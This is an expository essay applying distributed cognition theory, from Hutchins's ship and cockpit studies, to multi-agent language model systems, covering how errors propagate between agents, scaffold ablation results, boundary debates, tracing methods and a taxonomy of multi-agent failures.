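# Distributed cognition analysis of multi-agent language model systems

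## Distributed cognition and language model agents: the basic ideas

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies thinking as the work of a whole system of people, tools and practices. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it from fieldwork on navy ships in the 1980s and later in airline cockpits. The crews there worked together, using instruments, charts and paper, to determine such things as a ship's position or a safe landing speed. Researchers in human-computer interaction later adopted the approach. More recently, others have applied it, or parts of its vocabulary, to language model agents, though few of these studies use the full method. These agents are programs in which a language model plans, uses other software and acts on the results, often passing work to other agents or to people.

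### A ship's position

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, traces the project to a visit to the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship in November 1980, when he was aboard to study the people who ran its steam plant. He returned to the subject in 1984, intending to study how individuals think in their ordinary surroundings. He realised only after his first study period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across a team.

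One person can navigate a ship on the open sea, but on the ships Hutchins studied, a team of about five had to mark the ship's position on the chart every few minutes when close to land. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* briefly describes this routine, called the fix cycle. A bearing taker turns a telescopic sight, the alidade, until a landmark such as a church spire to the southeast lines up with a hairline. The bearing taker reads the spire's direction in degrees, in this case 135, and speaks the number into a telephone circuit. On the bridge, the bearing timer-recorder writes it in a log. The plotter, standing alongside, turns the number back into a direction and draws a line on the chart through the printed spire. The ship must lie somewhere on that line, and its position is the point where a line from another landmark crosses it.

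Nobody in this chain carries out the whole calculation. "Each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it," Hutchins wrote in a 1990 passage that Blomberg quotes. Done in the right order, these steps together compute the ship's position.

The case supplies most of the basic vocabulary. A *medium* is anything that can hold information for the work, such as the scale on the alidade, a voice on the telephone, the log, the chart or a navigator's memory. *Representational state* is the content that a medium holds at a given moment, in this case the spire's bearing of 135 degrees. *Propagation* is the movement of that content from one medium to another, often with a change of form. The angle becomes a spoken number, the number becomes digits in a log, and the digits become a pencil line. A *cognitive artefact* is a man-made object that holds or transforms such content as part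 of the work, such as the alidade, the log or the chart.

Changes of form matter because a mistake can be invisible in one medium and obvious in the next. Suppose the bearing taker says 153 instead of 135. Nothing about 153 looks wrong in the log. On the chart, the mistake rotates the line by 18 degrees, and if the spire is two miles away, the line misses the ship by more than half a mile. Two lines alone would still hide the mistake, because they would cross somewhere and give a position, so navigators plot three. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that three good bearings form a small triangle on the chart, and a bad one makes the triangle larger.

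Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams aboard several ships and found "surprisingly high rates of error", even though the teams' final output looked fine. The teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. In Seifert and Hutchins's account, a person needs four things to notice an error: access to the faulty action or some sign of it, knowledge of what should have happened, spare attention, and a perspective that makes the discrepancy visible. Bearing takers often lacked this perspective. They knew what the numbers were for, but their job was to read digits from a scale, and they had little reason to picture a direction. As a result, some mistakes they could have caught reached the plotter.

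The plotter was well placed to catch bad bearings, partly because of how naval careers happened to progress. Novices started by taking bearings and later moved up to plotting, which is the same path the data took. The plotter had therefore usually done the job that produced a bad bearing, and could guess what had gone wrong.

Team members also caught errors by watching and overhearing each other. The *horizon of observation* is the part of the others' work that a participant can see or hear while doing their own. A wider horizon gives more chances to notice a mistake, but only if people have attention to spare. Seifert and Hutchins point out that a heavy workload may both produce more errors and leave less attention for catching them. Some ships assign a qualified navigator, the evaluator, to watch the process without doing any of the computing. The evaluator could help with the calculations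 instead, which might lower the error rate, but then nobody would have checking as their only job.

### A cockpit's speeds

On the ship, information moves mainly from person to person. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, also published in 1995, describes the landing of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliner, in which the crew relies more on artefacts.

An airliner's wing works best at high speed. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats and flaps, movable surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wing, in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft comes too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew must work out a new set for each landing, and missing this step can cause a fatal accident.

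About 25 to 30 minutes before touchdown, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet of printed cards to the one for 122,000 pounds. The card lists 227 knots as the minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and 128 as the landing speed with the flaps at 40. The pilot posts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of their own airspeed dial to mark the four speeds.

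Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow. As the needle drops towards the marker at 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats, and the other pilot moves a handle to the matching label. Both pilots look at whether the needle is near the marker, so neither has to recall 227 at that moment, or even read it.

Another marker on the dial, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed on final approach. The pilot not flying must speak up if the speed differs from the target by more than five knots. The base of the marker covers about ten knots on that part of the scale, so the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of the marker instead of subtracting one speed from the other. The designers did not plan this. The engineer who wrote the specifications for the airspeed indicator in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they do not specify the width of the base.

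Hutchins objects to calling the speed bugs a memory aid, because they change the pilots' task and leave their memories as they were. Instead of remembering and comparing numbers, the pilots judge whether two things are close together. In his terms, the cockpit remembers the speeds, and the pilots' own memories are only one part of how it does so.

The media in the cockpit differ in how long they hold information, which affects what can go wrong. A spoken number is gone as soon as the pilot has said it, so the other pilot has to be listening. A speed bug holds its value through interruptions for the length of one approach. The printed card lasts for the working life of the aircraft, and nothing the crew does in flight alters it. Each card lists a weight with its speeds, so a pilot who chooses the card for the right weight also gets the right speeds.

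The same design means that a pilot who opens the booklet at the wrong page gets a complete set of wrong speeds, all consistent with one another. The pilot will read them out correctly and both dials will match the card, so checking the dials against each other or against the card won't reveal the mistake. Either pilot can catch it by comparing the weight printed on the card with the aircraft's actual weight, which is normally displayed a few inches above the card. They can do this at a glance at any time, if they think to look.

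Hutchins had flown as an observer on more than 100 flights when he wrote this account, but he calls it "somewhat stylized", and its procedures come from an airline's operations manual. It explains how the arrangement works when crews follow the procedures, but does not measure how often they fail to.

### Three kinds of distribution, and how to study them

*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) turned these studies into a general programme for research on people and computers. It describes three ways a cognitive process can spread, all of which occur in the cockpit. The work spreads across people when one pilot watches the speed and reports it to the other, who is watching the runway. It spreads between people and artefacts when a marker on a dial means a pilot doesn't have to remember a number. It spreads over time when the crew works out the speeds during a quiet part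 of the flight and uses them during a busy one.

An analyst therefore has to choose a *unit of analysis*, the set of components to treat as one system when explaining a result. Hollan and colleagues draw the boundary by function, including whatever takes part in producing the result, wherever it is. Philosophers dispute whether such a system really thinks, but an analyst can trace how information moves through it, such as a number from a card to a dial, without settling that question.

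The theory's method is *cognitive ethnography*, which involves closely observing real work and recording how people represent information, transform it and pass it on. The ethnographer interviews people, joins in where possible, and makes audio and video recordings of events. Aboard the ships, Seifert and Hutchins took notes throughout, made extensive audio recordings on two vessels and added video on another. The observer also has to know the work being studied. Hutchins had raced yachts as a navigator before he studied naval navigation, and for his cockpit research he held a commercial pilot's certificate and completed an airline training course for the Boeing 747-400.

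Observation reveals facts that no manual contains. Pilots, for instance, routinely leave the test pattern showing on the weather radar to remind themselves that a fuel transfer is still running. Hollan and colleagues argue that nobody could discover such a habit except by watching. They also describe how several manufacturers, without observing how pilots used the round airspeed dial, replaced it with a digital tape and so removed the features that pilots had been using to judge their speed at a glance. When observation is consistent with more than one explanation, Hollan and colleagues recommend an experiment.

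They also expected automatic recordings of how people use computer systems to become a more important source of evidence. Software also fits the theory's idea of a medium. In *Channels and Substrates*, Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026) apply distributed cognition to data analysis carried out across phones, headsets and wall displays. They count a variable in a running program as a medium, just like a printed page, and treat every boundary between two media as an interface where information may change form. Agent systems have many such boundaries, though language model agents are not the paper's subject.

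### How an agent system works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time, using patterns it learned in training. The input text, called the *prompt*, can include instructions, a question, documents and the conversation so far. The *context window* is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The model keeps no record of a task between calls, so earlier information can affect the output only if other software puts it back into the prompt.

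An *agent* is a language model run in a loop so that it can plan, call tools and act on the results. The model cannot open a web page by itself, so it writes a *tool call*, a request in an agreed format that names a search tool and the words to search for. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit and stops it.

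The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model. It consists of the prompts, memory, tools, control flow and permissions that make the model an agent. Since long tasks can outgrow the context window, many scaffolds drop older text or replace it with a summary. Many also provide a *memory file*, a document outside the context window that an agent can write to and read later, even in a new session. It serves some of the same purposes as the speed card in the cockpit, but an agent can usually overwrite its memory file, while a pilot can't change the numbers on a speed card in flight.

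In larger systems, an *orchestrator*, which may be an agent or a fixed program, splits a task into parts and gives them to *sub-agents*, each with its own prompt and context window. A *handoff* passes a task or a partial result from one agent or person to another. The scaffold may pause for *human approval*, typically before it sends a message, spends money or deletes something. Approval is one form of *oversight*, which means supervising agents so that people can recognise and correct their failures. Scaffolds commonly also save a *trace*, a record of a run's messages, tool calls, results and intermediate text.

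### One small task, four agents

Suppose a town council officer asks such a system for a one-page brief on whether injury crashes fall when towns lower their speed limit to 30 kilometres an hour. Four agents share the job: a planner, a searcher, a writer and a reviewer. The planner also acts as orchestrator.

The planner breaks the request into three narrower questions and saves them in a plan file. It gives the searcher one of them, which is how much crashes fell, if at all. The searcher calls a search tool, gets back a list of titles and short extracts, and opens a report. A conversion tool turns the report's pages into plain text, so a table becomes a run of words and figures. The table gives a fall of 19 percent, and its column heading shows that the figure covers only the streets where the speed limit changed. The searcher writes one line in a notes file, "injury crashes down 19 percent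 after the 30 km/h limit", followed by the report's title. When the searcher finishes, the scaffold discards its context window.

The writer starts with only the plan and the notes. It produces a clear paragraph, which includes the claim that injury crashes fell by 19 percent in towns that lowered the limit. The reviewer receives the draft and the notes and is told to check the draft against the notes. The figures match, so it passes the draft. The officer sees a tidy page on an approval screen and accepts it.

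The brief is now wrong. The fall applied to certain streets, and the officer has read that it applied to whole towns. The information passed through these media on the way:

| Medium | What it held | Who could read it during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's request | The question in ordinary words | Officer, planner |
| Plan file | Three narrower questions | Planner, writer |
| Handoff message | One of the three questions | Planner, searcher |
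| Search results | Titles and short extracts | Searcher |
| Report converted to text | The figure and the heading that limits it | Searcher |
| Searcher's context window | All the searcher had received so far | Searcher |
| Notes file | The figure and the report's title | Searcher, writer, reviewer |
| Draft | The figure, now applied to whole towns | Writer, reviewer, officer |
| Review message | A statement that draft and notes agree | Reviewer, planner |
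| Approval screen | The finished page and a button | Officer |

The trace holds a copy of nearly all of this, including the column heading. Someone who opened it could find the step where the limit on the figure disappeared, when a table row became a line in the notes. But the run could finish without anyone opening the trace.

This case closely resembles that of the wrong speed card. In both, an early step produces a faulty record, later steps copy it accurately, and a check that the copies agree finds no error. In the cockpit, though, the weight display is inches from the card, while the reviewer in this system cannot access the report. The reviewer may well run on the same model as the searcher, and so have the knowledge needed to read the table, but it lacks access, one of the four things Seifert and Hutchins list.

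Members of a bridge crew overhear one another without anyone arranging it, but a sub-agent has only what the scaffold places in its context window or lets it fetch. Whoever built the system therefore decided the sub-agent's horizon of observation, whether or not they thought of it in those terms. The officer's horizon is also a design decision, and this approval screen shows the page without the source. A builder could give the reviewer the full report and the officer a link to the table. Either change would make this particular mistake easier to catch, but the changes would take more computing and more of the officer's time. Showing everything to everyone might not help, since the computer simulations of communicating groups in Hutchins's book led him to conclude that more communication is not always better.

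Real agent systems can have many more agents, run for much longer and take actions that are harder to undo than sending a brief to a council officer. The same two questions apply to them, namely where errors enter the system and who is placed to notice them.

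## What counts as the system being analysed

An analyst must decide what belongs to a system before asking where errors enter it and who is in a position to notice them. For the crash brief, the system could be one model, all four agents with their files, or a larger arrangement that includes the council officer and the system's developer. Distributed cognition favours a wide unit of analysis.

### The argument, and an experiment that tests it

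The argument's premises are that results depend on how the components are arranged and that nobody can infer the results from the components alone. If both are true, anyone who wants to explain or evaluate a result has to look at the arrangement as well as the components.

In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, the philosopher Ronald Giere describes how he came to this view. In the mid-1980s he observed physicists at the Indiana University Cyclotron Facility. He sometimes took great pains to photograph an instrument apart from the other instruments and the researchers, an approach he later called "completely mistaken". To understand how the facility produced its data, he had to know how people and machines worked together, including how the work was divided between technicians and the physicists who had designed the experiment.

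Giere's laboratory example shows why the arrangement of parts might matter, but Giere did not try to predict the laboratory's output from a list of its parts. Researchers can try this with language model agents by building every combination of a few components, measuring each combination, and checking whether the effects of the components simply add up.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with five common scaffold components. The study does not use distributed cognition, but its evidence is directly relevant to the argument. The components are tool access; planning, an instruction to split the task into smaller goals; memory, which carries observations from one step to the next; structured reasoning, an instruction to work step by step; and reflection, a prompt after each step for the model to assess itself. Each component can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible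 configurations.

Liu tested the configurations on two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one source, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, scored by the share answered correctly. Each run used 100 questions and allowed at most four steps per question. Liu ran all 32 configurations on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and repeated the HotpotQA tests on a version with 70 billion.

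| Components | HotpotQA, 8B, first run | HotpotQA, 8B, average of ten runs | HotpotQA, 70B, one run | GSM8K, 8B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 | 0.22 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 | 0.33 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 | 0.43 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 | 0.24 |

On HotpotQA, the small model did best with tools alone. Its average score over ten runs was 32 percent higher than with all five components. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time if there were no real difference. On the maths problems, the best agent had three components. Liu stresses that in every setting some smaller set matched or beat the full one, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best of many alternatives will often beat any single configuration by luck. Claude Haiku 4.5,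 a stronger commercial model, did about equally well with tools alone (0.396) and with all five components (0.398).

The order of the components' instructions in the prompt also seems to matter. In a preliminary test, Liu changed only this order. For planning plus tools, the best and worst orders differed by 62 percent, though no single order was best throughout.

So the arrangement affects the results, at least for smaller models. It is harder to say whether anyone could have inferred those results from the parts. Liu fitted an additive model to the small Llama's 32 HotpotQA scores. It gives each component a fixed bonus or penalty and predicts an agent's score by adding up the values for its components. The model explained 91.6 percent of the variation between the scores, and 87.2 percent when it had to predict each score from the other 31. Adding terms for interactions between pairs of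 components lowered the second figure to 74.8 percent, so at first sight the effects seem to add up fairly well.

But most of that fit comes from tools. The 16 agents with tools averaged 0.204, and the 16 without them averaged 0.043. A calculation from Liu's published scores shows that this difference explains about 86 percent of the variation. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about two-fifths of what is left. The rest could be interactions among components or noise, and one run of 100 questions isn't enough to distinguish them. Liu also points out that the tool component includes the command for submitting an answer, so the agents without tools may have scored badly partly because they lacked it.

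Liu's examples of components that switch from harmful to helpful need similar caution. In the first run, adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094, to 0.254. But this four-component agent averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, the lowest of the eleven averages in the paper, so its high score in the first run was probably luck.

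Reflection provides better evidence. Adding it to tools lowered the small model's average on HotpotQA from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs, a statistically significant drop. It raised the larger model's score from 0.369 to 0.441 and the small model's maths score from 0.22 to 0.33, although both gains come from single runs. A developer could not tell from the reflection prompt alone whether it would raise or lower the score.

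The additive model does not avoid this problem, because Liu estimated its bonuses and penalties from the scores of complete agents. These estimates describe one model on one task, and a developer who applied them to the larger model would wrongly expect reflection to do little. The premise that nobody can infer results from the components therefore holds in a weaker form. A developer may be able to predict an untested combination from tests of other combinations, but not by examining each component on its own. This still supports the practical conclusion that a test score applies to a model in a particular scaffold, doing a particular kind of task.

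### How much of an agent's competence lies in its scaffold

Competence, like a score, may belong to the model and the scaffold together. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how people build agents. They argue that reliable agents depend on moving work out of the model and into lasting structures that people can inspect and reuse. The review draws mainly on the psychologist Donald Norman's idea of cognitive artefacts. It also borrows from distributed cognition, but doesn't use its fieldwork methods.

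Norman's account resembles Hutchins's explanation of the speed bugs. A shopping list replaces the task of recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising it on the page, without improving the shopper's memory. Zhou and colleagues see the same change in agents. A memory store lets the model look up earlier results, and a file of written procedures saves it from working out each one again. An agreed message format saves it from improvising every exchange with a tool or another agent.

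The main example is a coding agent that has to add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the change for review. The surrounding structures give the model notes to consult, rules to follow and software that checks its output, so it doesn't have to keep the project's layout, its conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt.

The example illustrates the claim but does not measure it. Zhou and colleagues say many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes around the model, citing earlier surveys and agent designs in their introduction. They discuss how to measure externalization only as a future direction.

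As a rough check, Liu's small Llama scored 0.047 on HotpotQA with no components and 0.284 with tools, while the model with almost nine times as many parameters scored 0.101 with no components. Adding tools raised the score more than using the larger model did, although the missing submission command inflates the gap. Memory slightly lowered the small model's scores on average. This doesn't refute the review, because a four-step task leaves little to remember, but it does show that moving work out of the model can have drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that stored memories and written procedures compete for space in the context window, which is one such drawback.

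The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explicitly discusses the unit of analysis. It describes agents that failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but played reasonably well once they had explicit steps for reasoning and verification. It also notes that an agent can keep a map or a notes file of its surroundings instead of relying on what the model represents internally. That record is then part of the system rather than the model, and people can open and check it.

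Saying that competence "belongs" to a scaffold can mean that the agent would do worse without it, or that the scaffold is part of whatever does the thinking. Zhou and colleagues make only the claim about performance, and say they are not committing to stronger claims about where a mind begins and ends.

### Studying a system without claiming that it thinks

Hutchins described the navigation team and its tools as perceiving, remembering and detecting errors, and Blomberg notes that he denied using these words only as metaphors. The philosophical objections are mostly to the idea that a whole system thinks or knows. Someone can reject that idea and still accept that the whole system is useful to study.

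The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that coupling is not constitution. A chart may affect a navigator's thinking at every step, and the navigator may keep adding to the chart, but this shows only that each affects the other, not that the chart is part of the thinking. According to Blomberg, they regard distributed cognition as a theory of naturally occurring computation. In their view, processes with the distinguishing marks of cognition happen to occur only in brains.

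Defenders of the wider view have given other reasons for including the chart. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a process we would call cognitive if it happened in someone's head should also count as cognitive when it happens outside. Clark later pointed out that people's skills develop around the tools they expect to have, so that inner and outer processes come to depend on each other in detail. Adams and Aizawa can still ask why either similar function or close dependence should be enough to include the chart.

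Even if these replies work for one person with a notebook, Blomberg doubts that they extend to a whole team. One proposed test places a system's boundaries where little information flows. This test counts against treating the navigation team as one system, because the telephone circuit between the bearing takers and the bridge carried only short messages in a fixed form. It would count more strongly against the four agents in the crash brief, because the writer received only one line of notes from the searcher's work.

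Giere takes a middle position. He counts instruments and diagrams as working parts of a cognitive system, and thinks calling them aids to someone's thinking understates their role. Blomberg explains that Giere treats "cognition" as a technical term that specialists may define as they need, but objects to using everyday words such as "believe" and "remember" for a whole system. For Giere, a ship's crew and their tools form a cognitive system because they produce knowledge of the ship's position. But he thinks this knowledge is in the heads of the plotter and perhaps one or two others, not on the chart or spread across the team.

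Vaesen objects in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition* that Giere's account still has all the marks of individual cognition. Giere replies in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that scientific cognition centres on humans but is not confined to them. His position is harder to apply to agent systems, because a long run may end with a file that nobody has read. Giere would presumably have to say that nobody knows what is in the file until a person reads it, unless the model itself can know things, which philosophers also dispute.

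None of these objections rules out studying the whole system. Critics who deny that it thinks can still accept that it computes. Blomberg, who leaves open whether such systems are agents, sees no problem with tracing information through a workplace when the aim is to understand the work and how technology contributes to it. In the crash brief, it is unclear whether the system "knew" that the 19 percent applied only to certain streets. The column heading was in the trace, but the writer, the reviewer and the officer never received it. An analyst can establish this and suggest a fix without deciding whether the system knew.

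### Where to draw the boundary

Even a wide unit of analysis needs a boundary. Giere points out that the cyclotron in his example ran on electricity from a power station that burned coal from mines in the western United States, so the cognitive system might seem to stretch from Indiana to Montana. He replies that an analyst can pick out the features that make a scientifically relevant difference to the output. A faulty detector would have changed the values the physicists recorded, whereas the coal, though necessary for the experiment, had no effect on them.

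This test excludes a data centre's power supply from an agent system, but it does not exclude the user, the developer or the model's training. A different question, a different prompt or different training might each have changed what the crash brief said. The error seems to move as the boundary widens:

| What the system includes | Where the error seems to lie | Repair this suggests |
|---|---|---|
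| The writer's model and its input | The writer applied a vague note to whole towns | A more careful model, or an instruction not to generalise |
| All four agents, their files and tools | The searcher left out the column heading, and the reviewer had no access to the report | Keep table headings in the notes, or give the reviewer the report |
| Those components and the officer | The officer approved a claim without its source in view | Put a link to the table on the approval screen |
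| All of these and the developer | The developer told the reviewer to check only against the notes | Change the instruction and test it on briefs with known errors |
| All of these and the model's training | Training may have favoured short notes over carefully qualified ones | Retrain the model or choose another |

Each row could be true, but they need different evidence. The trace, the prompts and the approval screen would settle the first four. The last would require comparing models or running the same model many times, because a single omitted heading reveals little about training. Different people would also have to make the repairs, since a town council usually can't retrain a language model.

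Timing helps an analyst decide what to include in the system. The officer took part during the run, so an analysis that leaves the officer out will miss the last chance to catch the error. The developer's work and the training happened earlier, and during the run they are present only as the prompt and the model's parameters. An analyst who wants to know why this run failed can treat both as fixed, as pilots treat the printed speed card. The developer and the training belong in the analysis when the analyst wants to explain why the prompt or the model is as it is.

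In Liu's experiment, the explanation for measured failures also depends on where the system boundary is drawn. On 19 HotpotQA questions, the small Llama scored above 0.3 with tools alone and below 0.1 with all five components. If the system is only the model, these failures look like the model's errors, even though the same model could answer the questions with tools alone. If the system also includes the scaffold, the failures come from the added components, although the harmful component varied. On 13 of the 19 questions, at least one component was safe to add while another was not. If the system includes the developer as well, the wording of the prompts may be a cause, because Liu wrote each component's prompt separately and suggests that tuning the prompts together might reduce the interference.

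An analyst comparing two systems has to draw the system boundary in the same way for both. Otherwise one may look worse only because the analysis counts its users' mistakes and leaves out the other's.

### When the agents are several in name only

In the older field of multi-agent systems, which dates from the 1980s, an agent must do more than run in a loop with tools. It must also respond to its surroundings, take the initiative, and compete or cooperate with other agents while taking account of their goals. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that many language model systems are called multi-agent but lack these characteristics. The paper comes from that older tradition and does not use distributed cognition.

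They accept that language models can respond and take the initiative, but find social behaviour missing. Developers mostly train each model by itself to answer users' requests. An orchestrator or a fixed workflow then makes several models cooperate by placing one model's output in another's prompt. Some systems only collect several answers and take a majority vote.

Few systems let agents act asynchronously, meaning that no agent has to wait for its turn. La Malfa and colleagues found 22 publications from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly modelled or discussed asynchronous agents. For comparison, they cite a list of more than 1,400 papers on multi-agent language model systems. They also examined over 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour (behaviour that appears only when the parts interact) and found that only a few defined a way to measure it.

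The opposing view, reportedly common among companies that build agents, is that orchestrators and workflows are enough to coordinate complex work. That may be true, but it implies that the coordination comes from the workflow.

The basic method of distributed cognition is largely unaffected by this criticism, because it never required every component to be autonomous. An alidade, for example, has no goals but can still be part of the system. Similarly, an analyst can trace the 19 percent figure from table to note to draft even if the four agents are one model called with four different prompts.

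The criticism does rule out explanations that assume agents behave like human colleagues. Calling a model "the reviewer" in a prompt does not give it the overhearing and shared experience that helped sailors catch errors, so an analyst who says the reviewer noticed or objected to something has to show which channel in the scaffold made that possible. The same caution applies to treating agent groups as partial analogues of organisations. If a workflow coordinates the agents, an analysis of why they worked together well or badly should include the workflow in the system, and often the person who wrote it.

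## How agent systems are observed and their failures traced

Seifert and Hutchins had to go to sea to learn how a bearing travelled from the alidade to the chart. In an agent system, the scaffold can save most of the equivalent record automatically. This makes it much easier to trace information from one medium to the next, which is a large part of cognitive ethnography. The rest of the method is harder to apply because some participants are programs and the people involved do much of their work outside the log.

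### What a trace leaves out

A trace records a model's input and output text, but not the computation in between. For the crash brief, it would show that the column heading was in the searcher's context window but missing from its note. It wouldn't show whether the model failed to connect the heading to the figure, or connected them and then dropped the heading to keep the note short. Unlike a real landing, the same step can be run many times with slightly different instructions, so an analyst can investigate which happened.

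Traces also miss some of what people do and think. The trace records that the officer clicked a button, but not whether the officer had spent an hour with the original report or hadn't read the page at all. Nor does a trace show why a record mattered to someone. A log of the weather radar's settings, for instance, would have contained the pilots' test pattern but not the fact that they were using it as a reminder.

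Logs from everyday use can be less complete than a full trace. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers typed requests to coding assistants. The developers used a tool that exports chats automatically, and had published the exports with their code. These exports do not reliably include attached images or the developers' clicks to accept, reject or cancel the assistant's changes. A reader can therefore see that a developer asked for a change, but may not be able to tell whether the developer kept it.

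### Comparing what people ask, do and understand

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) tried to fill some of these gaps with a workflow they call Say, Do, Understand. It separates three kinds of evidence: the prompts a developer writes, the activity visible in a screen recording, and the developer's explanation afterwards. For example, a request for the agent to run a test is the first kind, the developer running the test is the second, and the developer's account of why the code passes is the third.

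In March 2026, ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extend a golf competition application, which had about 67,000 lines of code and was new to all of them. They had up to two and a quarter hours for six tasks, which came with 136 automated tests. In interviews, they explained how they had worked and how their solution functioned. Three language models graded the answers, comparing each account of the solution with the code the developer had submitted. The grades for the first two tasks gave an understanding score out of 14.

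Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group for both test results and understanding. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding, admitting, "I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10. Test results alone would rank the first developer far above the second, although the first was probably much less able to notice a mistake that the tests missed.

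The developer with no understanding asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5 percent of prompts. The five developers with lower understanding asked for such checks in 21.9 percent of prompts, and the other five in 15.2 percent. Qiao and colleagues say that, with only ten people, this is just a pattern to test on a larger group. The measures also don't quite match, because the understanding score covers two tasks and the test results cover all six. The screen recordings are imperfect too, since a developer may leave a window open while looking elsewhere.

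Like cognitive ethnography, the workflow combines recordings, interviews, and evidence from the work itself, but Qiao and colleagues do not use distributed cognition. They total each person's activity over the whole session without reconstructing the order of events, so their results cannot be used to trace a piece of information from an error message through a prompt and into the code. They suggest that future studies link prompts and actions by time.

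### Which studies use distributed cognition

Some researchers adopt the theory explicitly. Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2025), in *Adopting the Theory of Distributed Cognition for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that designing AI teammates requires a deeper understanding of human teams, and they apply the theory to develop that understanding. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, use it to reinterpret 28 papers on collaborative writing. They argue that people who once planned, wrote and reviewed a text now plan, delegate and review, and so lose touch with the content. This is consistent with an experiment they cite, in which students struggled to quote from essays they had written with ChatGPT. But they observed no writers themselves and have not tested the interface designs they propose.

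Tang and colleagues' study of 11,579 programming sessions is a borderline case of distributed cognition analysis. It uses "distributed cognition" as the heading for one part of its discussion but cites no work on the theory there. The analysis draws on speech act theory, which classifies an utterance by what the speaker is doing with it, such as requesting or asserting. Tang and colleagues used a language model, checked against human labels, to classify 74,998 developer messages this way. About 24 percent of the messages reported a failure, usually by describing a symptom or pasting in an error message. About 4 percent asked the assistant to evaluate code or its output.

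Tang and colleagues conclude that developers are handing diagnosis, comprehension and validation to the assistant, which may become "the only judge" of its own work. The risk is real, but their data can't show how much of this work developers have handed over. They coded only the developers' messages, so a developer who had found the cause and typed "still gray" to save time would look the same as one who had no idea what was wrong. Tests that developers ran themselves may not appear in the chats at all.

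*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a month of observing sites where agents post, such as Moltbook, a social platform for agents that had 167,963 registered accounts when the data were collected. Many agents described similar memory systems, with a long-term file, daily logs, notes on tools and reusable instructions. Chen and colleagues cite Hutchins to argue that an agent with a limited context window depends on such files for continuity. The evidence is limited because one person coded the material, the researchers also ran agents on the platforms, and people may have written some of the posts. Shared default settings may also explain part of the similarity.

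| Study | What the researchers examined | Use of distributed cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Sidji and colleagues | Cooperation between people and AI | Apply the theory |
| Yukita and colleagues | 28 papers on collaborative writing | Apply the theory to earlier research |
| Chen and colleagues | Posts on platforms for agents | Cite the theory on external memory |
| Tang and colleagues | Messages from 899 developers | Borrow the term |
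| Qiao and colleagues | Ten developers at work | None, but supply relevant evidence |

### Sorting failed runs into types

The studies that look most closely at errors inside agent systems do not use the theory either. The most influential is probably the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what recurs in their cases instead of starting from a fixed list. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they studied more than 200 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve what the task required.

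Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces to check that different readers would apply the categories in the same way. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is high, but the sample was small. The agreement shows only that the annotators used the labels consistently, and they could agree on a label without having found the cause of the failure.

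The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below come from an earlier version of the paper, which is one reason published accounts disagree.

| Group | Share of failures | Some of the modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.94% | Resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
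| Task verification | 21.30% | Inadequate checking of outputs |

The shares show how the recorded failures divide among the groups, not how often agent systems fail. A different mix of frameworks or tasks could change the shares. The systems were built by 2025, and later models may fail in other proportions. Still, more than a third of the recorded failures were in the group concerning relations between agents, and evaluating each agent alone would probably miss these failures.

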